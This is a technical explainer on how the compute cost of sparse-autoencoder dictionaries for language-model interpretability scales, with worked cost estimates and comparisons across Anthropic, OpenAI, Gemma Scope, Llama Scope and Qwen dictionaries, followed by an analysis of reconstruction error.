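Olah compared such features to dark matter, which astronomers cannot observe directly but can detect through its influence. In this analogy, dictionary learning is a telescope. Early experiments found only the brightest stars, the most common and important features, and better methods reveal fainter ones. Without a significant breakthrough, Olah wrote, it may be "effectively impossible" to resolve features rarer than some level. Those could be the vast majority, although each matters less because it is uncommon. Olah liked the comparison partly because it suggests that researchers might study the invisible features indirectly, as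 astronomers do with dark matter. He considered it very uncertain, but not totally impossible, that some version of dictionary learning could be orders of magnitude more efficient.

Other estimates from Anthropic are in the same range. The Deccan Herald reported in May 2024 that Olah said the largest AI models likely contain billions of features. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that there may be "a billion or more concepts in even a small model", and compared this with the more than 30 million features found in Sonnet. The 30 million must include dead latents, so the comparison understates the gap.

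These estimates agree with each other and with the paper's "orders of magnitude", but they are not independent, because they come from one company and rest on much the same observations. None of them comes from actually counting features. A billion is best treated as a rough figure for the size of a dictionary that would cover many of the rare concepts a model represents.

### Would a billion latents find a billion features?

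Turning a number of features into a number of latents requires an assumption about how many latents each feature takes up. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, examined what happens when that number is not one. They treated training as a problem of allocation. Feature *i* is active with probability $p_i$ and receives $n_i$ latents, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss that remains on it. An ideal autoencoder with *N* latents minimizes

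$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i n_i = N$$

If each feature is either on or off, one latent is enough to represent it and a second adds nothing. With *N* latents, the best allocation is then one for each of the *N* most common features, so a billion latents represent a billion features.

The result can change if a feature is a manifold, a continuous shape such as a circle. Michaud and colleagues trained small autoencoders on points around a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, up to dozens, because each latent could cover a shorter arc. A large dictionary might therefore use latents to divide up a common manifold instead of representing rarer features.

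To see when this would happen, they assumed that frequencies fall with rank as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss on every feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If α is smaller than β, the number of features found grows in proportion to *N*. If β is smaller than α, it grows only as

$$D(N) \propto N^{\frac{1+\beta}{1+\alpha}}$$

For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, finding 85 times as many features would take about 570 times as many latents. In a simulation with β much smaller than α, a dictionary of 100 million latents found just 3 million features, even though only the most common feature was a manifold.

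Michaud and colleagues did not determine whether real dictionaries behave this way, and their strongest evidence suggests that these dictionaries may not. They got slow, steady improvement with hollow spheres, where every point lies at the same distance from the center. When they let that distance vary, as a feature's strength usually does in a real model, the autoencoders stopped benefiting after about two latents per dimension. They also looked for crowded latents in Gemma Scope, a public set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models. Latents crowded onto one manifold should point in nearly the same direction, but only a small number of Gemma Scope's latents did. In the dictionary they inspected more closely, the nearest neighbor of each of these latents was dead.

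Their estimate of α is less convincing. In two Gemma Scope dictionaries, the frequency of latents fell with rank to the power −0.74 and −0.57, from which they inferred an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. However, the exponent in their formula is −(1 + α), so these slopes would make α negative, which is in the harmless range. They also cautioned that latent frequencies may not match those of the underlying features.

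The Sonnet results cannot settle whether manifolds absorb most of the latents. If they do, the model of Michaud and colleagues implies that the rarest feature found has a frequency proportional to $N^{-(1+\beta)}$. For small β this is almost 1/*N*, which is also what Zipf's law gives when every feature takes one latent. A one-in-a-billion concept would need about a billion latents in both cases, but the cases would differ in how many distinct features those latents include.

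### Why the cost grows roughly with the square

The cost of training a sparse autoencoder depends mainly on its size and on the amount of data. A dictionary of *F* latents for a residual stream of *D* numbers has about 2*DF* weights, half in the encoder and half in the decoder. A standard implementation uses all of them on every token. If *T* is the number of training tokens, the total compute is

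$$C \propto D\,F\,T$$

Templeton and colleagues described the same relationship in terms of training steps. They used each token only once, in batches of fixed size, so the number of steps is proportional to the amount of data.

Larger dictionaries also need more data if they are to find rarer features. Templeton and colleagues assumed that an autoencoder has to encounter a feature some fixed number of times, say *k*, before learning it. The rarest features in reach of a dictionary with *N* living latents appear about once in *N* tokens, so

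$$T \approx kN$$

If *k* were 1,000, a billion living latents would need a trillion tokens. Provided that the share of dead latents stays the same, *F* is also proportional to *N*, and therefore

$$C \propto N^2$$

Going from 11.7 million living latents to a billion in one layer means 85 times as many latents and 85 times as much data, or about 7,000 times the compute.

The square relationship between rarity and compute also makes Olah's limit on observable features more definite. Finding concepts ten times as rare takes a hundred times as much compute. A lab that doubled its compute would reach concepts only about 1.4 times as rare.

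### Evidence on the exponent

Anthropic's scaling experiments give some indication of whether the exponent is really 2. In a study in its April 2024 update, Anthropic trained autoencoders on a four-layer transformer, varying the number of latents and the number of steps to find the combination with the lowest loss for each compute budget. Templeton and colleagues repeated the exercise on Sonnet. Over the range they tested, the lowest achievable loss fell approximately as a power of compute, and the best numbers of latents and steps each grew approximately as a power of compute. They used these trends to choose the number of steps for the largest dictionary, and found its learning rate by extrapolating from smaller runs.

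The best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. Suppose that the best number of latents grows as $C^a$. Compute is proportional to latents times steps, so the best number of steps grows as $C^{1-a}$, and "somewhat faster" means that *a* is a little more than one half. Turning this around, the compute for *F* latents grows as

$$C \propto F^{1/a}$$

which is slower than the square. If *a* were 0.55, the exponent would be about 1.8, and 85 times as many latents would cost about 3,200 times as much instead of 7,000.

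But this allocation minimizes the average loss, and a feature that appears once in a billion tokens has almost no effect on the average. The number of steps that minimizes the loss could be too few to learn such a feature. Templeton and colleagues also noted that the trend may change at higher budgets. In the April study, the team warned that the relationship between loss and useful latents may stop holding at a large enough scale.

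In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI measured the need for data more directly. They trained autoencoders until the reconstruction error had nearly stopped improving, and recorded how many tokens this took. For *n* latents, the number of tokens grew as about $n^{0.6}$ on the small model GPT-2 and $n^{0.65}$ on GPT-4. At the GPT-4 rate, total compute grows as $n^{1.65}$, so training 85 times as many latents would take about 1,500 times as much.

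Gao and colleagues argued that this trend "must break at some point". If the data grows more slowly than the dictionary, the number of tokens each latent can learn from keeps shrinking toward zero. With a fixed number of active latents per token, a dictionary 85 times larger would give each latent about a fifth as many examples on average under this trend. The measured exponent is therefore good evidence that the square rule overstates the compute needed for reconstruction at the sizes OpenAI tested, but much weaker evidence about the compute needed to find very rare features. A reasonable range for the exponent with the standard method is 1.65 to 2.

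### A worked example

Anthropic has not disclosed Sonnet's size, so comparing this compute with the compute used to train the language model requires a hypothetical example. Suppose the model has 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a residual stream of 8,192 numbers, and was trained on 15 trillion tokens.

A dictionary of 33,554,432 latents for one layer of this model has

$$2 \times 8{,}192 \times 33{,}554{,}432 \approx 550\text{ billion}$$

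parameters, almost eight times as many as the model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. That gives about 3.3 trillion operations per token for the dictionary and 0.42 trillion for the model, so the dictionary costs nearly eight times as much per token. Running the model as far as its middle layer to produce the activations adds only about 0.07 trillion.

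Training the dictionary can still take much less compute overall than training the model, because it uses far fewer tokens. Anthropic did not report how many it used for Sonnet. Its April 2024 update gives 200,000 steps as a reasonable default, with batches of up to 4,096, or up to about 0.8 billion tokens in total. OpenAI used 40 billion tokens for a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4. With that many tokens, the hypothetical dictionary of 34 million latents would take about 2% of the compute used to train the model.

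The next table scales this dictionary up to a billion living latents, keeping the share of dead latents at 65%. The last two columns give the required compute as a multiple of the compute used to train the model, and the final column assumes a separate dictionary for each of the 80 layers.

| How data grows with latents | Data | Compute | One layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 85 times | 7,000 times | about 150 | about 12,000 |
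| To the power 0.65 | 18 times | 1,500 times | about 32 | about 2,600 |
| Not at all | no change | 85 times | about 1.8 | about 140 |

In this example, every case takes more compute than training the model. Starting from 0.8 billion tokens instead of 40 billion makes every result about 50 times lower. One layer would then take about three times the model's training compute if data grows in proportion to latents, and less than the training compute in the other two cases. All 80 layers would still take between 3 and 250 times the training compute. The lowest of these figures is unrealistic, because a one-in-a-billion concept would probably appear once or not at all in 0.8 billion tokens.

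The result for a single layer therefore depends heavily on the data assumption. Two other assumptions have smaller effects. Without dead latents, the same billion live ones would need about 16 trillion parameters instead of 47 trillion, which would cut the compute by almost two thirds. This is plausible, since Gao and colleagues had only 7% dead latents in their largest dictionary. An implementation could also skip most of the work for inactive latents. It would still have to run the encoder on every latent to find the active ones, so this would reduce the compute by a factor of at most about six. Together, the two improvements would lower the estimate of 12,000 times the model's training compute to about 700 times, and the estimate of 150 times to about 9 times.

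The target number of living latents affects compute more than either improvement does. Under the square rule, ten billion living latents would take 100 times as much compute as one billion, and the estimates of the total number of features don't rule out ten billion.

If someone used as much compute on a sparse autoencoder for one layer of the hypothetical model as on training the whole model, they would get about 80 million living latents, assuming the square rule and the 40-billion-token starting point. If they divided the same compute equally among all 80 layers, they would get about 9 million per layer, fewer than Anthropic already had in Sonnet's middle layer.

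Researchers usually save the model's activations, which take up a great deal of space, and shuffle them so that the autoencoder does not learn patterns that depend on their order. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) describes how shuffling became a major problem during the team's work on a one-layer model in 2023. The training data came to 100 terabytes, or 100 billion data points of one kilobyte each. Under the team's first method, each of many parallel jobs had to read all of it, which took days.

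One token's activity at one layer of the hypothetical model takes up about 16 kilobytes at two bytes per number. Forty billion tokens would fill about 660 terabytes, and 85 times as many would fill 56 petabytes. Shuffling that much data is feasible with the team's later method, which can handle 100 petabytes in four passes, each breaking the data into pieces a hundred times smaller. Storage adds to the cost, but the full search is impractical for other reasons.

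### Dictionaries for every layer

The claim by Templeton and colleagues concerned the features in all layers, and the number of layers turns out to matter less than one might expect. A standard transformer layer has about $12D^2$ weights, while a dictionary for it has $2DF$. If every layer gets its own dictionary, the cost per token relative to the model is therefore about

$$\frac{2DF}{12D^2} = \frac{F}{6D}$$

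The number of layers cancels out, because a deeper model needs more dictionaries but also takes more compute to train. Modest dictionaries, with 32 latents for each dimension of the residual stream, would take about five times as much compute per token to train as the model. The 80 dictionaries in the example above have 4,096 latents per dimension and would take more than 600 times as much.

According to this formula, larger models would take relatively less compute to interpret if the number of latents stayed the same, because *D* is in the denominator. But the number would probably change, since Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error with a fixed number of latents active. Adding latents also reduced the error more slowly in larger models.

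Training every layer's dictionary from scratch is probably wasteful. Neighboring layers are likely to share many features, because the residual stream carries information from one to the next. A single dictionary for ten layers might avoid much of the repetition, but it would have to handle features that change between layers. In the hypothetical example where data grows in proportion to latents, only perfect sharing would remove the whole factor of 80, and dictionary training would still take about 150 times as much compute as training the model.

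### The price in dollars

Perrigo (2024), in *No One Truly Knows How AI Systems Work*, a report for TIME, repeated Anthropic's comparison with the compute used to train Claude and added in parentheses a price of "somewhere in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars". This could be the price of training Claude or of finding all the features. The first seems more likely, because the parenthesis directly follows the mention of training.

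On that reading, finding all the features would cost a multiple of TIME's figure. If training had cost $100 million and the hypothetical ratios applied, a dictionary of a billion living latents would cost about $15 billion for one layer and $1.2 trillion for all 80. On the other reading, the full search would cost at most hundreds of millions of dollars. That total would fit Anthropic's comparison only if Sonnet had been quite cheap to train.

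The Deccan Herald's report describes the search as too costly for all but the richest AI companies, which implies that a few could afford it. That may be true for a single layer under favorable assumptions. But the cost in the example would exceed what any company could plausibly spend on interpreting one model if the search covered all layers, the data grew in proportion to the latents, and the method did not improve.

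## What later large dictionaries cost

The worked example above used a hypothetical model, but since Anthropic's paper, several teams have trained large dictionaries on real models and reported at least part of the compute they used. OpenAI, like Anthropic, built one very large dictionary for a single layer of a commercial model. Google DeepMind and most later teams covered every layer of smaller, openly available models, with far fewer latents at each layer.

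### OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4

OpenAI published its dictionary in June 2024, a few weeks after Anthropic's paper. Gao and colleagues trained it on GPT-4's residual stream, five-sixths of the way through the network, with 16 million latents and 40 billion tokens. Only 7% of the latents were dead by the same 10-million-token test that Anthropic used. That leaves about 15 million live latents, compared with about 12 million in Sonnet's largest dictionary, which has twice as many latents in total.

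Two changes to training account for most of this improvement. The team started each latent's encoder weights in the same direction as its decoder vector. It also added a loss term that trains dead latents to predict what the active ones did not reconstruct, which raised compute by only about 10%. When Gao and colleagues left out such measures in smaller experiments, up to 90% of the latents died. The 65% share of dead latents in Sonnet's dictionary was therefore largely avoidable.

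Gao and colleagues still had to split the dictionary into 512 parts for this run, and a simple implementation could have been ten times slower at the largest sizes. Even with faster code, they did not have enough compute to continue until the reconstruction error leveled off, and they did not publish the run's total compute. A run of this size on the hypothetical 70-billion-parameter model would take at most about 1% of the compute used to train the model.

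Gao and colleagues also replaced GPT-4's activity at this layer with the dictionary's reconstruction, which made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The 10% measures the quality lost in reconstruction, not the compute used to train the dictionary.

OpenAI did not regard its dictionary as complete. According to its *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), a full map of the concepts in a frontier model may require "billions or trillions of features", which would be challenging even with the improved methods. The lower end matches Anthropic's rough figure, although OpenAI gave no calculation for it. A trillion features is a thousand times more than a billion and, under the square rule, would take a million times the compute.

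OpenAI added that many of its latents were hard to interpret, and that a dictionary at one point in the model doesn't show how the model computes its features or uses them later. OpenAI also trained on passages of only 64 tokens, which Gao and colleagues thought might be too short for GPT-4's most interesting behavior. Features that depend on a long context could therefore be missing because the passages were short, not because there were too few latents.

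### How slowly the error falls

Gao and colleagues also trained a series of dictionaries on GPT-4 to find the lowest reconstruction error for each compute budget. They divided the squared error by the error from always predicting the average activity, so 0 is a perfect reconstruction and 1 is no better than the average. The results fit the formula

$$L = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

where *L* is the error and *C* is the compute spent on the dictionary, as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The constant 0.09 is error that remains at any budget, according to the fit, and the next section discusses what it may consist of. Only the second term falls with compute.

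With ten times the compute, the part of the error that compute can remove falls by about 18%, because it is multiplied by $10^{-0.084}$, or about 0.82. Halving it takes about 3,800 times the compute.

| Compute, as a share of GPT-4's pretraining | Error from the formula |
|---|---|
| one billionth | 0.41 |
| one hundred-thousandth | 0.24 |
| one ten-thousandth | 0.21 |
| one hundredth | 0.17 |
| all of it | 0.15 |

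The formula comes from runs that used roughly a billionth to a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute, so the last three rows are extrapolations. If the trend held that far, a dictionary for one layer trained with as much compute as GPT-4 would still leave about 15% of that layer's variance unexplained.

The formula does not predict how many features a dictionary finds, so its discouraging result may not apply to completeness. Gao and colleagues called the approach "arguably unprincipled" for autoencoders. Researchers borrowed it from language model training, where the loss measures the quality of the predictions people want from the model. People use a sparse autoencoder for its latents, and reconstruction is only a means of learning them.

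A larger dictionary can also match the layer's activity more closely even if its latents are no more meaningful. If 32 latents may be active on each token, having more latents allows more combinations. In the extreme case, an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent per token, but it would in effect have a separate latent for every possible state of the layer and be useless for interpretation.

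A second formula in the paper predicts the error from the total number of latents and the number active on each token. It gives an error of about 0.43 for 100,000 latents with 32 active. A team that wanted only a low error could let 128 be active, which lowers the error to about 0.35 without adding latents. With 32 active, matching that error would take about 16 times as many latents.

Partly for these reasons, Gao and colleagues also compared dictionaries trained until the error had nearly stopped falling, and tested the latents directly. One test used 61 classification tasks, such as recognizing sentiment or the language of a text, and looked for the latent that best predicted the answer to each. In the 16-million-latent run, latents suited to these tasks began to develop only after about 10 billion tokens. Stopping the run there would have used a quarter of the compute, but would probably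 have produced few such latents.

### Gemma Scope

In July 2024, Google DeepMind released a very different collection, *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024). It includes dictionaries for every layer of two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, whose names give their approximate size in billions of parameters. At each layer, the team trained on the residual stream and on the outputs of the layer's two main parts: attention, which moves information between tokens, and the MLP, which contains the neurons. The collection also covers three layers of a 27-billion-parameter model.

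The collection has more than 400 dictionaries and more than 30 million latents. Each dictionary comes in several versions with different numbers of active latents, for a total of more than 2,000 versions.

The 30 million latents are spread over about 200 places in the models, and Lieberum and colleagues noted that many of them probably overlap, so the total is not directly comparable to the 34 million latents in Sonnet's largest dictionary. Most of the dictionaries have between 16,000 and 131,000 latents, and only three layers in each of the two smaller models have a dictionary with a million.

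The smallest dictionaries were trained on 4 billion tokens, the million-latent ones on 16 billion, and the rest on 8 billion. The largest dictionaries have 64 times as many latents as the smallest but used only four times as much data, far less than the proportional increase that rare features would require. The million-latent dictionaries still had about 15,000 tokens per latent, compared with about 2,400 for OpenAI's.

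Training one dictionary of this kind takes fairly little compute. On eight Google TPUv3 chips, the team's code processed a batch of 4,096 tokens for a dictionary of 131,000 latents in 45 milliseconds. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about a day. The total compute was large because the team trained many versions at many places in the model.

The stored activations took up about 20 pebibytes (a pebibyte is about 1.13 million gigabytes). Activations from a single place in Gemma 2 9B took up about 100 tebibytes for 8 billion tokens. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing this data for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating it by rerunning the language model. Storing it also let them train many versions on the same activations.

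### Two statements of the same cost

Lieberum and colleagues put their total compute at more than 20% of what OpenAI used to train its 2020 language model, GPT-3. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), put it at about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B. Both figures can be right if Gemma 2 9B took about a third more compute to train than GPT-3.

The usual rule of six operations per parameter per token suggests that it did. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3.2 × 10²³ operations, and 20% of that is 6.3 × 10²². Gemma 2 9B trained on about 8 trillion tokens, which gives about 4.3 × 10²³ operations, and 15% of that is 6.5 × 10²². Applying the same rule to the published list of dictionaries, with about five versions of each, also gives roughly 6 × 10²².

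Gemma 2 9B learned partly by imitating a larger model's predictions, a method called distillation. Google DeepMind left the compute needed to produce those predictions out of its calculation. Including it would put the dictionaries' share below 15%.

The 15% figure is consistent with Anthropic's claim that finding all the features would take more compute than training the model, because the claim was about a complete set and these dictionaries are small. By the same rule, one version of a million-latent dictionary on the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B took about 0.16% of the compute used to train the model. A dictionary of that size at each of the 42 layers would take about 7%.

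If each of these dictionaries had a billion latents and still trained on 16 billion tokens, they would take about 65 times the model's training compute. This estimate is low, because a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would occur only about 16 times in the data. The measured compute therefore fits Anthropic's claim well, if a complete set does need about a billion latents per layer.

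Lieberum and colleagues called their collection comprehensive because it covers every layer and sublayer, but they did not claim that it contains every feature. Google DeepMind wrote in its announcement that a language model can probably detect "millions or even billions" of features, but did not say how many latents a complete set would need.

### Llama Scope and Gemma Scope 2

Later releases mostly followed the pattern of Gemma Scope. In October 2024, *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) presented 256 dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. The dictionaries cover four places in each of the model's 32 layers, in two sizes of about 32,000 and 128,000 latents, and have about 21 million latents in total. A quarter of the dictionaries are transcoders, a variant that predicts the output of a layer's MLP from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing a single state.

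He, Shu and colleagues considered it satisfactory if about 10% of the latents were inactive over 100,000 tokens. This figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 7% or Anthropic's 65%, because many latents that are inactive for 100,000 tokens would activate at least once in 10 million. They reported that dead latents were rarely a problem, so they did not use OpenAI's extra loss term.

The team also found signs that the smaller dictionaries were missing concepts. In one group of related latents, a larger dictionary had a latent for Brexit, while the closest match in the smaller ones was a general latent for historical movements. Brexit is well known, so 32,000 latents are evidently too few even for some fairly common concepts.

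Google DeepMind released a much larger successor in December 2025. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has dictionaries with about 16,000 and 256,000 latents, and four layers of each model also have dictionaries with a million. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, around five times as much as the first release, and training over a trillion parameters. Neither source gives the total compute.

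The new release also includes dictionaries that span several layers, which could capture features spread across layers and avoid repetition between them. If each latent helps to reconstruct many layers, the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers, and so does the compute in a simple implementation. McDougall and colleagues used code that skips inactive latents to reduce the growth in compute to roughly linear, but the number of parameters still grew with the square. They limited these dictionaries to four layers for the three larger models, and only the two smallest models have versions that span every layer.

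To save training time, the team built the multilayer dictionaries from latents it had already trained on single layers. The first attempt included many latents from different layers that represented roughly the same concept, so the team added a step to remove close matches. This supports the earlier suspicion that training a separate dictionary for every layer duplicates a lot of work, although the paper does not estimate how much.

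A year and a half after Anthropic's paper, McDougall and colleagues wrote that sparse autoencoders "completely miss out on some features" that wider ones capture. They listed measuring how much is missing, and how much this matters in practice, as an open problem. Their team, one of the best equipped in the field, still had no standard way to measure coverage.

### Dictionaries trained in 2026

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries for three models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family. They covered the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs at every layer of the 1.7-billion and 4-billion-parameter models. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they had covered only the residual stream of the first nine layers. Each dictionary has about 16,000 or 65,000 latents and was trained on 5 to 9 billion tokens,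 depending on the model.

The millions in the title are a total across layers. Counting one dictionary for each place and size gives about nine million latents, and no single dictionary has more than 65,536. The team used 14 Nvidia H20 GPUs but did not report for how long, so the total compute is unknown. He, Wang and colleagues said that training and evaluating large collections takes a lot of compute, and they left larger Qwen models for future work.

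Larger dictionaries were not always better. In the smallest model, the 65,000-latent dictionaries for attention outputs preserved the model's predictions less reliably than the 16,000-latent ones with the same number of active latents. The team suggested feature splitting as a possible cause. If so, part of the extra compute went into subdividing features the smaller dictionaries already had.

*Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026), which uses dictionaries to choose training data for language models, gives more exact figures. One dictionary for the last layer of Qwen3-1.7B, with 64 latents for each dimension of the layer, took 29 hours on four Nvidia A100 GPUs. That is 116 GPU-hours, or about $230 at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The same procedure on a math model of similar size took 352 GPU-hours, about three times as many.

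None of these 2026 dictionaries is for a frontier-scale model. He, Wang and colleagues also list Qwen-Scope in their comparison, another 2026 release, which covers every layer of models in the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. Its dictionaries have at most about 80,000 latents, fewer than Bricken and colleagues used in 2023 for a one-layer model.

### The costs side by side

The table gives the size of individual dictionaries, not the total for each project. A dash means that there is no comparable published figure.

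| Model | Layers | Latents per dictionary | Tokens per dictionary | Compute or hardware | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet (May 2024) | middle layer | up to 34 million | — | — | 65% in the largest |
| GPT-4 (June 2024) | one late layer | up to 16 million | 40 billion for the largest | total not published; 512-way split | 7% in the largest |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B (July 2024) | all | 16,000 to 131,000; 1 million at three layers per model | 4 to 16 billion | over 20% of GPT-3's training compute; 20 pebibytes stored | — |
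| Llama-3.1-8B (October 2024) | all | 32,000 and 128,000 | — | — | target of about 10%, over only 100,000 tokens |
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B (December 2025) | all | 16,000 and 256,000; 1 million at four layers per model | — | 110 petabytes stored; over 1 trillion parameters | — |
| Qwen3-1.7B (May 2026) | last layer | 64 per dimension | 80 gigabytes of text | 116 A100 GPU-hours | — |
| Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B (June 2026) | all; first nine for 8B | 16,000 or 65,000 | 5 to 9 billion | 14 H20 GPUs, time not published | — |

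None of these projects tried to cover every layer of a frontier model with close to a billion latents per layer. The dictionaries for Sonnet and GPT-4 each cover only one layer and would need about 85 and 65 times as many living latents, respectively, to reach a billion. Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model, but the largest dictionaries it has for every layer would need about 4,000 times as many latents to reach a billion.

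Collections published since 2024 cover more models and more places within them, but none of the later dictionaries in the table has more than about a million latents. The largest publicly known dictionary for a commercial model is still the one that Anthropic called incomplete in 2024, though companies may have trained larger ones without publishing them.

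## Reconstruction error and comparisons between dictionaries

Tests with named concepts can only reveal gaps that someone thought to look for. Without a list of concepts, researchers can still study incompleteness by examining the part of the model's activity that a dictionary fails to reconstruct, and by comparing dictionaries of different sizes to see what the larger ones add.

### What unexplained variance says about missing features

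The dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained left up to 35% of the variance in Sonnet's middle layer unexplained. This doesn't mean that about a third of the features are missing. A feature that is active with probability *p* at strength *s* contributes

$$p(1-p)\,s^2$$

to the variance, which is tiny if the feature is rare.

Suppose 300 equally strong features, all at right angles to each other, are active on a typical token, and a dictionary has every feature except a billion rare ones, each active once in a billion tokens. On average, only one missing feature is active per token, so the missing features together account for about 0.3% of the variance.

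Suppose instead that frequencies follow Zipf's law, with the most common feature active on nearly every token, and that the dictionary contains the 12 million most common of 1.2 billion features. The missing 99% then account for about 23% of the variance. The two dictionaries lack roughly the same number of features, but their errors differ by a factor of about 70.

Some of the error also comes from sources other than missing features. Shrinkage, for example, makes a dictionary underestimate activations. If a dictionary had a latent for every feature but underestimated every activation by 20%, it would still leave 4% of the variance unexplained. The 35% is an upper bound for all three Sonnet dictionaries, so it can't be used to work out how much the error fell as they grew.

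Anthropic's steering experiments do not show that the unexplained part of Sonnet's activations is unimportant. When the team turned a latent up or down, it changed only the dictionary's reconstruction and then added the original error back, so the model kept whatever information the dictionary had failed to capture.

### Dividing the error into parts

To learn more from the error, researchers have to separate its causes. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to do this in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using the public dictionaries from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. They use "dark matter" to mean all the unexplained variance, while Olah used the term for features too rare to find.

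They start from a simple model of the error. If a dictionary has learned the *m* most common features, then the error on one token is

$$\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}} \;=\; \underbrace{\sum_{i>m} w_i\,\mathbf{y}_i}_{\text{missing features}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbf{d}}_{\text{dense part}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbf{r}}_{\text{introduced error}}$$

where $\mathbf{y}_i$ is the direction of feature *i* and $w_i$ is its strength on that token. The dense part is activity that doesn't consist of a few sparse features, such as random noise. The introduced error comes from features that the dictionary does have but represents with slightly wrong directions or strengths.

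Nobody can observe these three terms separately in a real model, so Engels and colleagues measured how much of the error a linear map could predict from the layer's activity **x**. Each number in the prediction is a weighted sum of the numbers in **x**. Missing features should be fairly easy to predict this way if they lie mostly in directions that the learned features don't use. Introduced error should be harder to predict because it depends on which latents cross their activation thresholds.

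The researchers collected about 247,000 activations, fitted the map on 150,000 of them and tested it on the rest. It predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary, and about half overall. In a similar test, predictions of only the squared length of the error explained between 70% and 95% of the variance. The predicted error had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with **x**. Shrinkage would make the two point in almost the same direction, with a similarity close to 1, so it was not the main reason the error was predictable.

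Larger dictionaries had less error, and a linear map could predict a smaller share of it. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the nonlinear error, which the map could not predict, stayed at roughly the same fraction of the layer's variance as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active latents per token was fixed. Almost all the benefit of a larger dictionary therefore came from reducing the linear error. This would be expected if the missing features are in the linear part and larger dictionaries gradually learn them.

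The pattern was weaker in four other layers, where the nonlinear error also fell somewhat as dictionary size increased, though these layers had too few dictionaries for a firm conclusion.

Engels and colleagues tested their interpretation on artificial activity whose features they knew. They treated one dictionary's reconstructions as the activity, hid some of its latents to create missing features, and added controlled amounts of noise to imitate the other two terms, the dense part and the introduced error. Their estimates correlated strongly with the added noise, at 0.98 for the dense part and 0.90 for the introduced error.

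The method failed a second check, in which the researchers built the activity from 100,000 random directions instead. The estimated nonlinear error changed with the number of missing features, even without any noise. So the method seems to work if the missing features are arranged like the ones a dictionary has already learned. That is plausible for features slightly rarer than those in the dictionary, but much less certain for features a thousand times rarer.

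The researchers also trained a new sparse autoencoder on each part of the error from one dictionary. The one trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower in an automated test of interpretability. These differences support dividing the error this way, but they are small. The new dictionary explained 41% of the variance in the nonlinear part, so that part may also contain some learnable features, or the new dictionary may have learned the regular mistakes of the original one.

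### Does a constant error mean that some structure is out of reach?

The formula that OpenAI fitted to its GPT-4 dictionaries includes a constant error of 0.09, which no amount of compute removes. According to Engels and colleagues, the OpenAI team speculated that the layer's activity has some denser structure, such as Gaussian noise, that sparse latents cannot represent well.

Simple geometry shows why more latents help so little with noise. If a dictionary's *N* directions are random and the noise fills *D* dimensions, the single best direction captures a share of about

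$$\frac{2\ln N}{D}$$

of the noise vector's squared length. In 4,000 dimensions, this is about 0.7% for a million latents and 1% for a billion. An error of this kind would look constant over any range of sizes that a lab could test.

The constant would not strictly be fixed, since an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct even noise. But such a dictionary would be useless for interpretation, so the constant may still mark a practical limit on what larger dictionaries can achieve.

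Engels and colleagues found signs that two kinds of error contribute to the limit. When they extrapolated the total error in the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B to very large dictionaries, it leveled off above the nonlinear error. Some linear error would therefore remain at any dictionary size, and they attribute it to the dense part of the activity. The remaining nonlinear error would consist mostly of mistakes that the autoencoder introduces.

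Both conclusions depend on extrapolation. Gemma Scope's dictionaries for this layer range from about 16,000 to a million latents, and a dictionary with a billion would be a thousand times the size of the largest. Over a 64-fold range, it is difficult to distinguish a curve that levels off from one that keeps falling very slowly.

The limit depends on sparsity as well as size. Allowing more latents to be active on each token lowered the nonlinear error but made the description less sparse. Keeping the dictionary fixed but replacing its encoder with a slower search for a good combination of latents on each token reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5%. This left the nonlinear error almost unchanged, so a weak encoder probably isn't the main cause of that error.

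Dictionaries from other parts of the model helped more. Reconstructions of the components that feed into the layer predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error, so some of what one dictionary misses can be recovered from another. The layer's own reconstruction predicted 50%, but Engels and colleagues warn that this result is partly by construction, because the error is calculated from the reconstruction.

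A constant error term in a scaling law is therefore weak evidence that dictionaries cannot learn some sparse features. The error may come entirely from dense activity and from inaccuracies in features that the dictionary has already found. A dictionary whose error has fallen to this constant could still lack many features, because the rarest ones add so little to the variance.

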